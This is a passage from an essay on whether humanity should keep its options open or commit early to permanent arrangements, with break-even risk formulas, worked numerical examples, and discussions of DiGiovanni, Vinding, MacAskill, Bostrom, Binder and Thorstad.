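There are also reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on this argument. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing it is good in expectation on most of the moral views they consider. Any civilization that took humanity's place would probably share fewer of our values. The universe may already contain suffering that humanity could relieve. Using what they call wild guesses, they estimate that humanity would relieve at most about twice as much suffering as it deliberately caused, assuming its self-interested activities did no net harm. Winston also rejects making extinction more likely, and recommends putting some effort into improving the future humanity will have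 if it survives.

The objection is weaker against the case for preventing lock-in. Protecting humanity from an asteroid does little to determine who will be in charge a thousand years later, but preventing a permanent dictatorship directly affects both who is in charge and whether anyone can replace them. A reader asked Winston to change the post's title for a similar reason, saying that people might take it as a criticism of keeping options open in general.

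Preventing lock-in isn't always good either. Winston points out that a bad lock-in might still block something worse. Suppose a permanent constitution is certain to achieve 0.5V, while an open society has an 80% chance of achieving 0.9V and a 20% chance of falling under a cruel regime that lasts forever. If that regime is worth 0, the open society has an expected value of 0.72V, and people should stay flexible. If the regime is worth −2V, the expected value is only 0.32V, and they should accept the constitution.

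Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes will give a cruel regime a very low value, and so may have a strong reason to accept locking in a mediocre constitution. But that reason holds only if the constitution can keep such a regime out, and one that concentrates power may make it easier for the next tyrant to take power.

### What if we can't foresee the consequences?

All of these calculations assume that we can at least roughly compare the consequences of keeping options open with those of closing them. Since 2025, a debate has developed over whether we can. DiGiovanni started it with a series of essays on "unawareness", by which he means that we can picture many possible outcomes only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarizes the argument in three premises, which concern impartial altruism, the aim of doing what is best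 for everyone affected, anywhere and at any time:

- To justify preferring one action to another on these grounds, we need some reason to expect that it would have the higher expected value if we could add up all the consequences.
- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
- For any two actions, our understanding is in fact that coarse.

If he is right, impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

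DiGiovanni argues that people who rely on rules of thumb need to explain why following them would lead to better consequences overall. For the rule of keeping options open, the obvious explanation is that future people will know more than we do. But as Gloor points out, they must also want the right things and have the power to act. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, argues that optimism about protecting humanity's future depends on judgment calls that may not be reliable. The belief that our successors would do more good than harm with their options seems to be one of these judgment calls.

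DiGiovanni argues that we have no reason to expect the good and bad effects we haven't thought of to cancel out exactly, because discovering a new possibility should also change what we believe about the ones we still haven't discovered. Critics object that we are unaware of many things in everyday life and still make sensible decisions. He replies that we understand everyday problems much better. Engineers deciding whether to keep a nuclear repository open for a century know a lot about rock and steel, but nobody knows as much about civilizations spread across the stars.

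Magnus Vinding defends a form of option value against this argument. DiGiovanni represents our beliefs with a range of reasonable probabilities, and prefers one action to another only if it has the higher expected value throughout the range. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) thinks this test, the maximality rule, is too strict. Suppose that keeping an option open is worth anywhere from −1 to 100 compared with doing nothing, depending on the probabilities we use. Under the rule, we can't prefer keeping the option open to doing nothing, or the reverse, because the range includes both negative and positive values.

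Vinding proposes treating justification as a matter of degree. One of his measures divides the midpoint of the range by half its width, so that 1 means fully justified and −1 means fully unjustified. On this measure, a range from −1 to 100 scores 0.98, a very strong reason in favour, and a range from −60 to 40 scores −0.2, a weak reason against.

He recommends doing research to improve our estimates and building up flexible resources, such as money and capable people, that altruists can use once they know more. He thinks unawareness is a reason to build up these resources, because they would help people act on discoveries nobody has made yet. But altruists who broadly share his aims would control the resources, so his proposal is closer to a student keeping her own options open than to humanity leaving a decision to whoever comes next. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a flexible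 path is best for a whole civilization.

In the comments, DiGiovanni replied that building up resources may have large unintended effects, such as influencing which institutions or values become permanent, and that these may outweigh the intended effects. Vinding agreed that such effects were very plausible, but said they should weaken the case for a strategy without eliminating it.

Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that Vinding shared second prize in a competition that drew 76 essays critiquing DiGiovanni's argument. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the winners hadn't significantly changed their minds. Another judge, Jesse Clifton, thought the ranges were too vague to support even a judgment of degree. He also objected that Vinding's way of comparing two actions can give the opposite result when we add the same background events to both. So whether we should keep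 an option open might depend on the welfare of distant aliens we can't affect. MacAskill and Assadi rejected theories that put a ceiling on value partly because those theories have the same implication.

DiGiovanni's argument doesn't support the committed path either. If we can't compare the total consequences, nobody can justify a permanent world government by claiming it would make the whole future better. He accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. Fairness between generations could be another, and a leader might refuse to impose a permanent constitution simply because the people who had to live under it would have no say.

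## How much extra catastrophe risk is it worth taking to keep options open?

Keeping options open may be worth some extra risk now if it lets humanity make a better decision later. How much risk depends on how likely humanity is to avoid existential catastrophe with its options open or closed, and on how good its future will be in each case if it does.

### Adding survival and quality together

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi combine the two in one formula. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which somebody wastes the time or money that the action would have used. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. A future that contains a catastrophe counts as zero. The overall impact of the action is then:

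(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The term before the plus sign is the existential impact, which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The term after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good a surviving civilization will be. In the Strong World Government case, forming the government has an existential impact of +0.01V and a trajectory impact of −0.05V, so it does more harm than good.

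In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the same two quantities to argue that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as surviving. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it survives, its future will be worth 10% as much as the best feasible one, figures close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the value of the best feasible one.

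Eliminating all the risk would raise the expected value from 8% to 10%. Leaving the risk alone and making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. Raising the value of a surviving civilization from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk, because an 80% chance of 12.5% also has an expected value of 10%.

The comparison depends heavily on the starting figures. The first three rows below use MacAskill's, and the last uses a more optimistic view of surviving civilizations, which reverses the result.

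| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from eliminating all risk | Gain from reaching the best future | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 80% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

These ratios measure the size of the possible gain but not how easy it is to achieve. Nobody knows how to make a civilization ten times better, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view.

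Survival and quality also make each other more valuable. In the first row, achieving both would gain 92 points, 18 more than the 74 points from adding the separate gains. Those extra 18 points require humanity both to survive and to make good use of its future. Anyone who expects later generations to improve the future therefore has more reason to protect them.

People have to survive in order to reflect, so the value of improving reflection depends on humanity's chance of survival. Arel (2025) illustrates how strong this connection can be in *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, a review draft whose conclusions he doesn't yet endorse. Suppose humanity has a 44% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 33% chance of reflecting successfully, which would make the future ten times as good. An extra percentage point on either chance is then worth the same. If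 successful reflection would instead make the future infinitely better, an extra point on its chance of success would be worth only a third more than an extra point on survival.

### The break-even rule

To find the break-even risk, let s_C be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the committed path, and V_C the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Call the same quantities s_F and V_F on the flexible path. The two paths are equally good when s_F × V_F = s_C × V_C. The lowest acceptable chance of survival on the flexible path is therefore s_C × V_C / V_F, and the largest acceptable fall in that chance is:

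Break-even risk = s_C × (1 − V_C / V_F)

The flexible path is worth no extra risk of catastrophe if it leads to a future no better than the committed one. If it leads to a future twice as good, people should be willing to give up to half their chance of survival for it.

The acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of the two values. Someone who thinks the future could contain 10^16 lives should accept the same risk as someone who thinks it could contain a million times as many, because a larger future increases the loss from extinction and the gain from a better decision in the same proportion. *With the future of the world in your hands*, a forum essay about how long to think before a momentous choice, contains a similar result. When delay means missing out on growth, the size of the stakes cancels out, and the answer depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast the stakes would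 have grown.

MacAskill's figures imply a surprisingly high break-even risk. If a flexible path would raise the value of surviving from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible future, people could let their chance of survival fall from 80% to as low as 64%, because the improvement makes the future 25% better. Someone who already expects survival to be worth 90% of the best feasible future could justify a fall of at most 8 points from the same 80%, because no path could make the future more than about 11% better.

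### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the world's leaders have a best guess about which permanent constitution humanity should adopt, and that guess has a 60% chance of being right. The right constitution is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0.5. Assume for simplicity that committing now carries no risk of extinction. Committing now then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

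On the flexible path, people keep studying the question. Half the time they find the right constitution and adopt it. Otherwise, they end up as well off on average as if they had committed at the start. If humanity survives, the flexible path is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. The break-even risk is 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%.

If people find and adopt the right constitution only one time in ten, the flexible path is worth 0.82 and the break-even risk falls to about 2.4%. This may be the more realistic case, because people have to discover the answer, accept it and be able to act on it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed about half the time. If each has a 50% chance, all three succeed only one time in eight, and the break-even risk is 3%.

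A failed attempt might also leave people worse off than if they had committed at the start, since a worse group may take power in the meantime or people's values may deteriorate. The table shows how much this matters. An entry of "None" means people should commit now even if the flexible path is just as safe.

| Chance of finding and adopting the right constitution | Break-even risk if failure is worth 0.8 | If failure is worth 0.7 | If failure is worth 0.6 |
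|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | None | None |
| 25% | 5.9% | None | None |
| 50% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% |

If people are very likely to learn and act well, how bad failure would be hardly affects how much extra catastrophe risk is worth taking, but if they have only an even chance, it determines whether any is. In that case, lowering the value of failure from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the break-even risk from 11% to zero.

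The risk worth taking also has an upper limit. Even if people were certain to find the right constitution, the flexible path would be worth only 1, and the break-even risk would be 20%. Leaders who were 90% sure of their best guess could never justify a risk above 5%, however good their successors were at learning. The limit is higher if mistakes are more serious. If a wrong constitution were worth 0.05, committing would be worth 0.62, and an even chance of success would justify a risk of about 23%.

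### When the danger recurs every year

Learning takes time, and the danger may continue until people finish learning. The extra risk may therefore accumulate, rather than being the one-time amount assumed so far.

Suppose that in each year of waiting there is a chance h of extinction and a chance λ that people find and adopt the right answer. Once they have adopted it, they are safe and their future is worth 1. Discovery comes before extinction with probability λ/(λ + h), so that is also the value of waiting. Waiting beats a perfectly safe commitment worth V_C when λ/(λ + h) is greater than V_C, or in other words when:

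h < λ × (1/V_C − 1)

If λ, the yearly chance of discovery, is 1% and V_C is 0.8, people should wait only if the yearly risk of extinction is below 0.25%, so discovery must be more than four times as likely as extinction.

A yearly risk of 0.25% adds up to about 22% over a century. Ord estimates a one-in-six existential risk over the next hundred years, or about 0.18% a year, which is only a little below the limit. But h should include only the danger that committing now would remove, since dangers equally likely on both paths don't affect the choice.

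Because only the ratio of λ to h matters, slowing everything down improves the odds only if it reduces the danger by a larger proportion than it reduces learning. In an appendix, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the value of a one-year pause in science, assuming that society faces no risk of a civilization-ending event from new technology that year. If such a pause also stopped people from learning what they were waiting to learn, they would be safer that year but no closer to a decision.

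The yearly rule leaves out a good deal:

- It gives no value to the years people spend waiting, which is reasonable only if the future after them is very long.
- It assumes that a failed search does no harm except through extinction.
- It treats the answer as something people find all at once, when they may improve their understanding gradually.
- It keeps both chances constant, so if waiting is worthwhile today, it will be just as worthwhile in a thousand years.

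The last assumption is the least realistic, because the easiest questions usually get answered first and λ then falls. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, people in the example should commit to their best guess once their chance of an answer drops below 0.4% a year.

If people learn gradually, there also comes a point when they should stop waiting. Suppose that the best available constitution is worth 0.8 today, the ideal is worth 1, and each year people close about 1% of the remaining gap. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, they should commit after about 79 years. By then the best available constitution is worth about 0.91 and they have had a 92% chance of surviving to adopt it, so waiting has an expected value of 0.84, compared with 0.8 for committing today. At a yearly risk of 0.25% or more, they should commit immediately.

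If the commitment isn't perfectly safe, people should be willing to accept more risk while waiting. For example, a permanent world government might have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe of its own. Committing would then be worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the highest acceptable yearly risk of waiting would rise from 0.25% to about 0.39%. But if the same 10% risk would also remain after a successful wait, it would reduce the value of both plans by the same proportion, and the limit would stay at 0.25%.

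### Published models of when to act

The yearly rule is a special case of one that Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive in *Why wait?* for decisions in biology, psychology, economics and machine learning. The rule is to wait while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates become equal. The discount rate includes any risk of never collecting the reward. In the constitution example, a 1% yearly chance of gaining 0.2 makes a reward of 0.8 grow by 0.25% a year on average, which is exactly the limit found above.

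Tannira and Bettencourt also point out that observers can't distinguish slower growth in rewards from faster discounting. If a government refuses to wait, they can't tell from that alone whether it fears a catastrophe or doesn't expect to learn anything.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers when to switch on a superintelligent system that might itself cause extinction but would otherwise protect humanity from every other threat. Waiting makes the system safer but leaves people exposed to those threats. The best time to switch it on is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of success equals the yearly risk of extinction from everything else.

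If the system's risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, people should switch it on once its risk has fallen to about 1%, which would take about 30 years from a starting risk of 20%. A selfish government that faced a 1% yearly risk to its own survival would switch it on earlier, at a risk of about 9%. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity, if it made the system just safe enough for such a government to switch it on.

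In Binder's model, the only outcomes are success and failure, and all successes are about equally good. We can therefore use it to estimate how long to wait for a safer system. To estimate how long to wait for a better constitution, we would have to replace the chance of success with the value of the best commitment now available.

#### Waiting from the standpoint of people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks a similar question but counts only the interests of people who already exist. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it prevented aging and disease. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was less than 97%. This limit comes from the same break-even formula, with 40 years as V_C and 1,400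 as V_F. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Under this formula, the better path is the one that offers enough extra value to justify its danger, whether or not it keeps options open. In Bostrom's case, that path is the irreversible launch.

His result differs so much from the earlier ones partly because of whose interests he counts. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% of them die each year, and for them that is a yearly hazard of waiting. If a commitment worth 0.8 would end most of those deaths, people who cared only about the present population would wait for a better one only if they had more than a 10% chance of finding it each year. People who count future generations equally would treat each death as a terrible loss, but not as the end of humanity's future. As Bostrom notes, he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile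 from this impersonal standpoint if they reduce existential risk.

He also considers a version in which developers learn about a system's safety by testing it. The best plan is then to launch quickly if the system keeps passing the tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. In most of his scenarios, the average delay is fairly short because he assumes that safety improves fastest just after the system becomes available to study.

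#### Partial steps and rivals

People may be able to adopt a risky technology gradually instead of committing completely or delaying completely. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that a firm can expand but never scale back. The firm and its regulator learn about the dangers both from using the technology and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on expansion that changes as new information arrives, gives the regulator the best possible worst-case guarantee, even if the firm cares less about the harm than society does.

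The cap is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator will still want to enforce it later. This is important for any plan to keep options open, because a government may sincerely promise to stop waiting after 79 years, or to halt a technology if it proves dangerous, and then prefer something else when the time comes. But the proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which would be much harder if the technology were spread across competing countries.

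Rivalry can also eliminate the benefit of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends models of business competition in which uncertainty gives firms a reason to delay, but the fear of losing a winner-takes-all race gives them a reason to hurry. Suppose a country is deciding whether to wait, and a rival might impose a permanent constitution that the country values at only 0.5. Even with no risk of extinction, a yearly chance of about 0.7% that the rival acts first would make waiting worse than committing now. If the rival makes the same calculation, both would rush into commitments that neither thinks are ready.

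### Will the danger ever pass?

Most of these models assume that humanity will be safe once it has made its choice. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r. The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

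In this model, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth exactly one extra century, whether the risk per century is 20% or 2%. If the risk is higher, eliminating it this century improves people's chance of survival more, but they are also less likely to survive later centuries, and the two effects cancel out. Thorstad concludes that people can't argue from high risk alone that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

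They also need what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level if humanity survives. His later paper, *High risk, low reward*, shows how low the risk has to fall and how soon. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the perilous period | Perilous period of 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
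|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity is very unlikely to survive it, so the level of safety afterward makes almost no difference.

Persistent risk has less effect on the break-even risk, because it reduces the value of a good constitution and a mediocre one in the same proportion. It does, however, leave people less time to use what they learn. Suppose people's arrangements are worth 0.8v per century while they are learning and 0.9v per century afterwards, and they must accept the extra danger at the start. If the persistent risk is 0.1% per century, the break-even risk is about 11% whether learning takes one century or five. If the persistent risk is 20% per century, the break-even risk is 9% when learning takes one century and only 4% when it takes five.

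The choice is hardest when only the committed path makes humanity safer. Suppose people face a permanent risk of 1% per century under a constitution worth 0.8v per century. A freer society worth 0.9v per century would be better only if its own permanent risk stayed below about 1.12% per century. People who would accept a one-time risk of 11% should therefore accept only about 0.12 percentage points of extra risk per century if that risk is permanent.

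#### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

The most obvious reason to expect lasting danger is technological progress. If existential risk is high because people have invented more destructive technologies, further inventions could raise it. Thorstad considers several arguments that the risk will fall instead.

One argument for the time of perils hypothesis is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that its defenders, including Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan, say little about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. He accepts, for example, that countries might become more united and care about everyone's safety instead of only their own. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would make the problem at most 20 times as important to them. The hypothesis requires a much larger fall in risk than that would explain.

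Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that risk might rise for a while and then fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in wealthy countries. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. *High risk, low reward* describes this as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but raises several objections. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about existential risk fear new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since equipment for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. And countries may spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

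In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) distinguish the risk of remaining in a dangerous condition from the risk of the changes that lead out of it. This matters for the break-even risk because faster progress shortens exposure to the first risk but may increase the second.

Settling space may not help much either. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Thorstad notes that Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Most of the danger comes from human activity, and settlers could bring that danger with them.

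Thorstad doesn't try to answer a further argument, that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is the kind of committed path that worries people who want to keep options open. If only such control could make humanity safe, the flexible path could compete with it only at the very low rates of permanent risk calculated above. The committed path would lose its main advantage if it couldn't make humanity safe either.

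### Risk aversion and futures worse than extinction

The calculations so far treat a 50% chance of a future worth 1 as equal to a certain future worth 0.5. Many people would prefer the certain one. A simple way to represent this preference is to take the square root of each outcome's value, so that a wrong constitution worth 0.5 counts as 0.71, while the right one still counts as 1 and extinction as zero.

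In the constitution example, using the square root makes committing worth 0.88 and the flexible path 0.94, so the break-even risk falls from 11% to about 6%. It falls because learning protects people against a mediocre future, which the square root makes less bad compared with extinction. More risk-averse people will accept even less extra risk. If they value the logarithm of outcomes, extinction is infinitely bad, and no extra risk is acceptable when a perfectly safe commitment is available.

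A milder adjustment makes less difference. Bostrom takes a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics research, and applying it to the constitution example gives a break-even risk of about 9%. In his own model, risk aversion makes people wait longer before launching a superintelligence, because the launch might kill them. Risk aversion therefore favours whichever path is less likely to end in extinction, even if that path is irreversible.

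In a model by the economist Charles Jones, which Houlden (2024) summarizes in *The AI Dilemma*, people choose how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that how long they should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer, they have little reason to risk their lives for more growth. A civilization that already expected to achieve most of what it valued would likewise have little reason to risk its survival for more.

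These results assume that extinction is the worst possible outcome. If some futures are worse, the break-even risk can be much higher or lower, depending on which path is more likely to lead to them.

Suppose that people who stay flexible still find the right constitution half the time, but that when they fail, they might fall under the control of a cruel permanent regime, an outcome worth −2. An overall 3.6% chance of that outcome would reduce the break-even risk from 11% to zero.

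Now suppose that committing too early could produce the cruel regime. If the leaders' best guess has a 60% chance of being right, a 35% chance of being an ordinary mistake and a 5% chance of producing that regime, committing is worth 0.675. The flexible path, with its even chance of success, is worth about 0.84, so the break-even risk rises to 19%.

If the committed future is worse than extinction on average and the flexible one is better than extinction, people should stay flexible no matter how dangerous that is. If both are worse than extinction on average, a break-even risk no longer makes sense, because on these figures a higher chance of extinction would count as a benefit.

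### What if we doubt every number?

Nobody knows any of these figures. An optimist about present knowledge might think that our best guess has an 80% chance of being right, that a wrong constitution is worth 0.7, and that if we wait, people have a 10% chance of finding and adopting a better answer. The break-even risk is then about 0.6%. A pessimist might put those figures at 40%, 0.2 and 70%, which makes the break-even risk 39%, more than 60 times as high. Both views seem defensible.

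The break-even risk also depends on how good the worlds destroyed by a catastrophe would have been. MacAskill, drawing on an argument by Trammell, points out that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in the long run, so its future would probably be worse than average even if it were saved. If the worlds lost on the flexible path would have been only half as good as the average world on that path, the break-even risk in the constitution example doubles to 22%.

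When people take a risk only once, they can use their average estimate of how good each path will be. When a risk recurs, using the average yearly risk can give the wrong answer. Suppose people have a 1% chance each year of finding the answer, and the yearly danger of waiting is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.49%. If the danger were known to be the average, 0.25%, waiting and committing would each be worth 0.8. But under this uncertainty waiting is worth 0.83, because the lower danger would raise its value more than the higher danger would reduce it.

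Uncertainty about learning has the opposite effect. Suppose the yearly danger is 0.1% and people don't know whether they could ever answer the question. They are equally likely to have a 2% chance of answering it each year or no chance at all. If they are determined to wait until they succeed, waiting is worth only 0.48, because half the time they will wait until they die out.

They can do much better by giving up if they make no progress. Each year without an answer makes it less likely that there is one to find. After about 69 years, the chance that they are making real progress has fallen from 50% to 20%, and they should commit to their best guess. With this plan, waiting is worth about 0.83, slightly more than committing at the start, and most of that value comes from being able to stop waiting.

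People act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that believing extinction risk is high makes people less patient, much as a high interest rate would, and so can make them less willing to invest in preventing extinction. The exception is an intervention they expect to work, because they can then lower their estimate of the risk.

The same impatience could lead to a premature commitment. Suppose leaders have a 1% chance of finding the right constitution each year, and they believe the yearly danger is 0.5% when it is really 0.1%. They will value waiting at 0.67 and so choose a permanent constitution worth 0.8, although waiting is worth 0.91. A leader who already wanted to impose that constitution would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger.
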